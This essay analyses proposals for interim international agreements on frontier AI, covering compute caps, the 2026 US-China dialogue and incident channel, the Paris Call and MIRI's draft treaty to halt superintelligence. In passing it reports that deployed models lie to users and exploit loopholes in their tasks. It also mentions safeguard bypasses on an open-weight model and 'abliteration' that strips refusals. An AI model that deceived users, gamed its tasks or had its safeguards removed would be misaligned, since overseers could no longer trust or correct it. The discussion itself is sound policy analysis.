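# Interim international agreements on frontier AI and limits on company control

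## What an interim agreement is, and who controls frontier AI today

An interim international agreement on frontier AI would be a deal between states to limit or monitor the most capable general-purpose AI systems until a fuller agreement replaces it or the parties meet conditions they set at the start. As of early December 2026, no such agreement is in force. Some governments, researchers and AI companies want one soon, before any country or company gains a lead that the others cannot contest, because the leader would then have much less reason to bargain.

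Two questions recur in the debate: whether states can reach a limited, early agreement and, if so, whether they could also use it to limit what a few companies control. The questions depend on each other because private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a state can promise other states very little about it unless it can make its own developers comply. A government that restrains only its own developers also faces the objection that foreign developers will carry on.

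### Kinds of agreement

In international law, the title of a document matters less than what its parties intended. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out how states make and leave treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The United States uses the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the senators present have voted for it. An executive agreement does not need that vote. The president can conclude one under the president's own constitutional authority, or Congress can authorise or approve it by ordinary majorities. Both kinds of executive agreement bind the United States towards other countries.

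A political commitment is a public promise that is not legally binding. A government that breaks one damages its reputation or loses whatever the other side then withholds. The United States treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment and left it in 2018. Companies can make such promises too.

An interim agreement commits its parties to negotiate a more complete one, called the definitive agreement. The two terms describe how long the parties intend a deal to last, whatever its legal form. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a definitive one. In American terms, it was an executive agreement, which Congress approved by joint resolution.

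A temporary agreement also needs exit rules, and the Vienna Convention supplies defaults for treaties that lack them. Finke (2026) discusses three of its articles in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Article 54 allows a party to leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Article 62 lets a party invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke's example is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That argument would be hard to win, since anyone negotiating such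 an agreement today already foresees this possibility.

Finke considers an agreement that caps the computing power used to train any one AI system and raises the cap when the parties meet a relaxation condition. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that no party can switch off another's chips, and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If that is right, a treaty and a political commitment differ less in practice than on paper, at least between governments. The difference is larger inside a country, because a political commitment does not compel companies to do anything, while a treaty can, though usually only after the legislature passes a law to implement it.

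### Compute

Finke's cap, like many other proposals, is based on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. During training, computers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well on its training data. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Regulators have set FLOP thresholds above which a developer must report a training run or submit to extra checks. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

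A run of that size needs a large data centre. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or 30,000 of them a little over three months. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers pack them close together on very fast networks. Belfield thought a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power (the electricity demand of a city of a million people) and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Data centres on that scale are hard to hide and slow to build. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned time to build a gigawatt-scale site, although one company completed a frontier data centre in around four.

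The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Belfield notes that many steps in this chain have one to three companies, whereas each item on the export-control list for nuclear technology has six to 59 manufacturers. An inspector of AI chips would therefore have fewer factories to watch than an inspector of centrifuge parts. This comparison matters only as long as AI capability continues to depend on compute. Belfield states this assumption, and better algorithms have since weakened it.

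### The leading developers

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier developers in the United States (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and a changing group of dozens in China. The best-known Chinese companies are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai, also called Zhipu (which makes GLM). The American companies mostly keep their model weights private and sell access, while the Chinese companies often publish theirs. Anyone with enough chips can download, run and change these "open-weight" models.

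The American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they sometimes give a new model only to selected users. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an outside analysis found a similar gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry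 found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

The newest figures suggest that China's best models were about four months behind US models in general ability in autumn 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and US developers have made every frontier model on it since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Washington policy group SCSP, gives index scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so a five-point gap equals a little over four months. This conversion is rough. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models eight points and four months behind closed ones, which implies a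 faster frontier and a shorter lag. On the other hand, US companies released stronger models in November, after SCSP's comparison.

Individual releases have swung opinion more than these averages justify. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for commercial AI, judged that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have disappeared. A week later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 had taken full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for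 the strongest American models. The lag depends heavily on which skill one tests. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.7%, but a percentage on a benchmark does not show how long the trailing side needs to catch up.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that, for an agreement, the current Chinese lag matters less than how it would change if the leaders slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). That second part would presumably grow more slowly if American developers paused, and some evidence suggests it is large. Better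 defences against distillation have helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad.

### What the companies control, and what governments can see

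In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, argued that outside China a handful of companies control every aspect of AI, including what the models can do, who gets access, and how and where people use them. They also argued that only these companies understand most of what they are making. They concluded that AI companies should sign international agreements alongside states. They made an exception for China because it has tied its technology companies into the state, so limiting company control there would mostly move power within a system that officials already dominate.

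"Every aspect" covers several powers that can come apart, and a government might limit one of them and leave the rest alone.

Possession of the model weights is the most basic form of control. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. A company that publishes its weights gives up this control permanently because it cannot recall the copies. Governments can examine an open-weight model as freely as anyone else, but for a closed model they depend largely on the access the company grants.

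Compute is easier to observe. Officials can find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, and can track part of the chip trade through export licences. The Business Times reports that since 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department has also required licences intended to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. But officials can't tell from any of this what the chips are calculating, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions from the outside.

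A company can also use a new model internally, for its own coding and research, before customers know the model exists. Outsiders see this use least because there is no product to test, and officials learn mostly what the company reports. An agreement that regulated only releases would not cover internal use, however capable the model.

Release decisions determine who gets a model, when, and with which safeguards. Companies still make most of these decisions, although US officials delayed or reversed some in 2026. Under a voluntary White House framework, the government reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. Nobody can undo the release of an open model, but the framework did not cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

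Companies also know things about their systems that nobody else does, and this is where governments have made the most progress. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. For the comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which let them measure abilities that are hidden in the public versions. The public has less information. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish their training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes, and developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without training code. Even the official testers can measure only the models they have access to, so they can't test a stronger model that a company hasn't disclosed.

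### Five views

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do. Some want governments to start with small, practical commitments that build on the 2026 talks between American and Chinese officials. Others want the United States and China to agree to stop or slow frontier training. A third group wants states to set up a provisional regime with working institutions now and settle its permanent form later. Many sceptics think states cannot reach a treaty strong enough to matter, and others would oppose such a treaty even if states could reach it.

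## The view that governments should start with small, practical commitments

Supporters of small first steps want governments to agree now on emergency contacts, common testing methods and warnings about accidents, and to leave limits on training or release for later. They have in mind emergencies in which silence would hurt both sides. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese security experts urged both governments in September 2026 to prepare for one such emergency. In their scenario, an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and Washington or Beijing has minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked. The experts belong to a dialogue whose work helps inform the official talks.

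A message could change that decision. If the government of the country where the system originated can quickly say that nobody ordered the operation and that engineers are shutting the system down, the other government has a reason to wait. It can watch whether the intrusion stops rather than take this on trust. The sender shares no model weights and gives up no capability. A cap on training is much more demanding, because a country that obeys it falls behind if its rival cheats. If a rival is dishonest over a hotline, the honest country is roughly where it would have been without one.

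The Cold War hotline is a precedent for starting with a small, practical commitment. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. The hotline did not limit any weapons, but during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate an attack on a US ship, so that Moscow would not misread the flight.

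A hotline helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary, although the two militaries had had a telephone link for years. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments therefore need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Officials who meet regularly know whom to call and can agree in advance on what they mean by words such as "incident". The balloon episode also supports the gloomier reading that Beijing sometimes cuts contact deliberately to show displeasure, a problem that regular meetings would not solve.

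Small commitments are also quick to make, because a political commitment does not need a legislature's approval. American officials proposed an AI alert system to their Chinese counterparts at talks on the weekend of 20 September 2026, and both governments had announced one by 26 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the result was not a major breakthrough, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

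### The Trump–Xi commitments

The alert system came out of talks in New York between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The American proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) reported that some experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses, such as those in cybersecurity, and on rules for communicating in a crisis. Cybersecurity is a natural place to start because criminals in any country can download a capable open-weight model and use it against targets in both the United States and China.

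Xi's visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of outcomes. Both lists include a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a session in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they use different names for the technology. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet the White House released late on 25 September, calls the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), Xinhua's summary of the Chinese release, refers to an "AI dialogue" and "AI-related incidents" and does not mention the new name.

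Disagreement over what "superintelligence" means hardly matters for a telephone line, but it would matter in a treaty. Most researchers use the word for AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, while the US government now applies it to all AI. A clause restricting superintelligence could therefore cover either a hypothetical future system or every chatbot on the market.

Neither government defined an incident, which is a more practical gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody outside the talks could tell which events would justify using the channel or what kind of notice the two sides would give each other. This was no clearer two months later. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted each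 government to be able to warn the other quickly if a model from its country was involved in a serious incident. Officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. The memorandum may also be useful for AI, since generals would probably learn of an AI-run cyber operation before the finance officials who negotiated the incident channel did.

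Bessent gave the fullest account of what the American side wanted from the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Exchanging testing methods is more ambitious than setting up a hotline. If American and Chinese testers measured dangerous abilities in the same way, their governments could later write a limit that meant the same thing in both countries. But sharing a good test for cyberattack skills, for example, would also show the other side how to measure progress towards them, so the two governments will probably share the less revealing tests first.

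Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The terms are unclear because the public account rests largely on a television interview in which he described them in more than one way. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover software that sorts drone footage or schedules supplies. The second would let each military decide for itself which strikes are major. Both leave open what "involved" requires, so an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds could arguably count.

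In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this statement in their summaries of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding is potentially more important because it covers far more of what armies do, but it is much less precise. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

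It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and the two presidents discussed AI there, but that was not a working session between specialists. The Washington think tank Brookings advertised an online discussion for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel. A missed date would be an early warning sign, because American and Chinese officials held a session on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and no second round followed before the Biden administration left office.

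### China's stated position

In public, Xi has asked for more than Trump has offered. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Trump agreed to the alert system, but The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Xi's phrase about human control had already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023. In it, China also supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and barriers that disrupt the supply of technology. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang went further and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

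Beijing wants both safeguards and access to technology, and the second demand conflicts with American export controls. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. The new American licensing rule for Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. An incident channel lets the two governments avoid this dispute, but a cap on training would raise it, because China could reasonably ask why it should accept a common limit on AI while the United States alone decided how many advanced chips it could buy.

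Outsiders cannot easily judge how sincere China's position is. China trails the United States in AI and so has an interest in slowing it, and it risks little by calling for rules that Washington has already rejected. But a government that wanted only propaganda would have less reason to agree to an incident channel, which could oblige it to admit its own companies' failures. The practical way to find out is to offer something specific and see whether Beijing accepts it, which is one of the better arguments for small steps.

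### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together a different group on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers took part, in person or by video. Some signed a declaration, which France published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the Trump–Xi commitments, the declaration includes promises from companies.

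Six states signed on the day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. So did ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Canadian government's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), also names four civil-society signatories, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation. The declaration remained open to others. A day later, the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

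The Paris Call is weaker than the length of its signatory list suggests because of who did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that Google, Meta and China did not sign, nor did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussion. Two of the three American companies at the frontier signed, and no Chinese developer appears on either list. Several signatories do not train frontier models. Synthesia, for example, makes video avatars, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built.

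The signatories made promises of quite different strength. All of them committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control over AI systems. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. They also committed to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation.

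The developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a good deal to the company's judgment. They promised to have a means of stopping any model operations "within their control", even while a model is still in training or only the company's own staff are using it. Covering internal use is valuable because a rule about releases would miss it. But the signatories did not specify when a company must use this means of stopping a model, or who besides the company could order it to. The promise also excludes copies that others run from published weights, because the developer cannot shut those down.

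On open-weight models, the developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users can remove a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. They made a firmer promise to provide whistleblowers with secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks on reasonable grounds without fear of retaliation.

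The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared limits on risk. The complaint looks fair when the Paris Call is compared with an earlier declaration it cites as groundwork. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if they could not keep the risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds and no government could enforce the promise, but it did specify what a company would do if it found the risks too high. The 16 included Google, Meta and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Paris Call therefore has fewer of the important developers, and its text is weaker on limits to risk.

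A defender could answer that Paris adds things Seoul lacked, such as shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels and common reporting formats, and that governments need these before they can enforce any limit. This seems right, but somebody has to build them, and on incident reporting the signatories promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also may not have agreed on how important verification is. The French and Dutch versions list it among the urgent results the signatories want, while the Canadian version omits the word from the same sentence.

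### Other proposals for cooperation

The Paris signatories also cite a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which leaders from more than twenty countries issued on 21 September to ask for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed, which makes Macron's initiative seven weeks later look partly like an effort to regain the lead. In a joint paper, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, have also argued for cooperation. Their countries don't host a frontier developer, so they can't restrain one by themselves, but they can help draft common rules and provide a neutral place to negotiate them.

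Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed an international body for "technology stability". The phrase recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 group of large economies created it after the 2008 financial crisis. Its decisions are not legally binding, but they have affected private companies. Every year it publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. A similar body for AI could identify the most important developers and leave enforcement to their home governments. The arrangement worked for banks because the United States and the other financial centres supported it and because regulators already had power over their own banks, but it is not clear that either condition holds for frontier AI.

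Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the G20. Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that London intends to bring international AI standards to it. The United States and China are both members, which is an advantage, but the G20 works by consensus, and the United States, which presides in 2026, has asked the group not to govern AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed a framework for AI risks, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

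A proposal reported by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains diplomats and military officers, is more ambitious in form but narrower in subject, limiting an agreement to four extreme risks. Negotiators would avoid most disputes about AI, since governments that disagree about censorship, copyright or employment could keep their own policies and still share an interest in preventing a catastrophe. However, a list of risks does not correspond to a list of models, because attackers can use the same model to find software flaws that defenders use. Negotiators could quickly agree that AI must not cause a certain disaster and then spend years deciding which models, tests and safeguards the agreement covers.

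### Triggers, offices and consequences

A commitment works in an emergency only if officials know what triggers it, who has to act, and what happens next. Most of the 2026 commitments leave at least one of these unclear.

| Commitment | Trigger | Responsible office | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | A date, November 2026 | Bessent speaks for the US side; no permanent office announced | None announced for a missed session |
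| US–China incident channel | A "serious" incident, undefined | None announced | None announced |
| Human involvement in military AI | A "major" military action, undefined | None announced | None announced |
| Paris Call: shutdown mechanisms | No condition for using them | Each developer | None |
| Paris Call: evaluation results | No deadline for publishing | All signatories jointly | None |
| Paris Call: incident sharing | "Serious" incidents and warning signs, with no common classification yet | None; signatories will explore a mechanism | None |
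| Paris Call: whistleblower channels | A reasonable concern about systemic risk | Each signatory government | Protection from retaliation |

The whistleblower promise comes closest to passing, and it is also the one that a government can carry out entirely at home.

The incident channel could pass too, and a Cold War agreement suggests how. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon it was also had to try immediately to make it harmless. The agreement thus specified when to use the hotline and what had to be done about the incident. In 1987, the two governments added permanent centres in Washington and Moscow to handle such notices. An equivalent for AI might require a government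 to report any unauthorised operation by one of its country's AI systems against the other's critical networks, and to have the developer stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI could do so with the shutdown mechanisms they promised in the Paris Call. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers have made no such promise in Paris.

Supporters of small steps can take some encouragement from this history, since the 1963 hotline was also very limited at first. But the centres came 24 years after the hotline. Chinese models trail American ones by months, and both are improving quickly, so negotiators who moved at that pace would be adding rules for systems that nobody uses any more.

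Another weakness of the channel is that Washington does not automatically know what a private company's model is doing, whereas it knew where its own nuclear warheads were. Before it can warn Beijing, somebody at the company has to notice the problem, recognise it as serious and tell an official. The company may hesitate because a report could bring bad publicity or delay a release. The government may also hesitate, because a warning reveals to a rival what the model can do and that its safeguards failed. In 1986, the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. A model that gets into a foreign network emits no radiation for a neighbour to detect, so concealment may be more tempting.

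Even a modest international channel gives governments a reason to demand more information from their own developers. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents to a named office within hours would make the channel far more useful, and either country could adopt one without the other's consent. The rule would limit company control only a little, since companies would still decide what to train and release, but they could no longer decide alone whether anyone hears about a failure.

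The main dispute is whether small steps lead to larger ones. None of the 2026 texts commits its parties to negotiate a definitive agreement, so none is an interim agreement in the full sense. American officials seem to regard the talks as a supplement to competition. Bessent said after Shenzhen that US companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Critics fear that leaders will point to a hotline as proof that they have dealt with the problem. But it is hard to name a larger agreement within reach in September that the hotline displaced. The critics' worry would become more serious if a government cited the existing talks as a reason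 to refuse a specific offer of limits. Supporters can guard against this now by asking for a date by which the dialogue must define an incident.

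## The view that the United States and China should stop or slow frontier training

Some researchers want governments to restrict training itself, starting with the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based. They fear a future AI system that nobody could shut down once it was running. Hotlines and incident channels deal with systems that already exist, and a warning from the other government would come too late to stop such a system.

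Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put this idea into a short draft treaty in November 2023. Its main provision was a global compute cap, which would ban the development of any AI system that used more than an agreed amount of computing. Governments would also prepare emergency responses, protect whistleblowers, promise to avoid an AI arms race and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap. Two newer designs are far more detailed. One would halt frontier training until developers know how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. The other would slow training so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030.

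### The case for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It argues that engineers can't write goals into a model by hand or check which goals it has picked up, because nobody can read its weights in any detail. Models on the market already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues expect harder versions of these problems in systems more capable than people, where a failure could be impossible to undo.

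Supporters of a halt don't claim to prove that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance is far more risk than governments accept from other technologies, such as nuclear power. That figure is based on opinion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. The exact number matters little to the argument, because even a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 80 million lives. Whether a halt would work matters much more. If it collapsed after ten years and the race resumed with more chips, the danger could be as great as before, or greater.

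### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft has fifteen articles. Article I bars each party from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in its territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only need to establish how large a training run was and whether anyone had approved it.

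Articles II and IV set the limits, which the authors call their best guesses. The largest cluster anyone could own without monitoring is 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The last column shows how long each amount of training would take on a cluster of that size.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
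| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | Over two years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned | Over ten weeks |

These limits would have ruled out GPT-4, whose training run was about 20 times the maximum size, and DeepSeek-V3, whose run was three times the maximum. Companies could keep running both models, along with the others that passed 10²⁴ FLOP before the agreement (there were between 50 and 100 by mid-2025), but the tighter limit on further training, or post-training, would apply to them. Many of these models are open-weight, so people will go on using them, but according to the paper, governments can stop anyone from improving them very much.

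For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show officials its code and data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre and either able to refuse. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. An American company would thus need Chinese consent to train even a medium-sized model. This would drastically reduce companies' control, although they would keep their chips, existing models and customers.

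Articles V to VII cover the chips. Each party would have 120 days to move all clusters above the 16-chip limit into declared sites and register them, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, using cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. New chips would go straight from the factory to monitored sites. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, could also cap annual production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips for a later race.

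Article VIII contains the most contentious part of the draft, its restrictions on research. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, they would cover training spread across many sites, more efficient AI chips, and methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute they need. Officials would review some of this work, and governments would make the rest illegal to carry out or share. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Article IX would require each country to have an agency that enforces the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for restricted research, so officials could interview many of them. Article X would add short-notice inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

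Under Article III, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. A technical body would write detailed rules and track chips, subject to a veto by either member. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Deadlock is dangerous because developers can build better models within the same compute limit as algorithms improve, so the agreement would gradually weaken if the two governments couldn't agree to tighten it.

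The agreement would give parties five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation (Article XI), and the technical body could secretly test new models to help set the thresholds (Article XIII). The parties would review the agreement every three years (Article XIV), and a country could leave after 12 months' notice (Article XV).

Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, because the draft presumes that parties will refuse such sales. A country that joined could keep using its chips under supervision, which gives it a reason to sign. Taiwan, home of TSMC, could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

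The harsher Article XII allows parties to impose sanctions on a state or company that persists in trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, to launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. Parties can take these measures even against countries that never accepted the rules, and a nuclear-armed country might retaliate. MIRI answers that governments frightened enough by superintelligence may attack anyway. The agreement would at least require them to try other means first (except in an emergency), limit the damage, and let the Council review their actions.

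### Why the MIRI authors reject slower measures

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to act until a model looks dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. If a company unexpectedly produced a dangerous model, officials would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, since the model could cause harm, or help design its successor, on chips approved for ordinary work. Scher and colleagues also expect that chips would spread during the wait and that some governments would build secret data centres.

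If only the United States stopped, it would gain little time. By one estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but neither country enforced the limits elsewhere, another developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

They also explain why a cap on compute isn't enough without limits on research. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third every year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP could match GPT-4 after about seven years, since GPT-4 took 2,000 times as much compute and 3⁷ is about 2,200. A small cluster below the monitoring threshold could then do the run in a week. Sudden advances could shorten the seven years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

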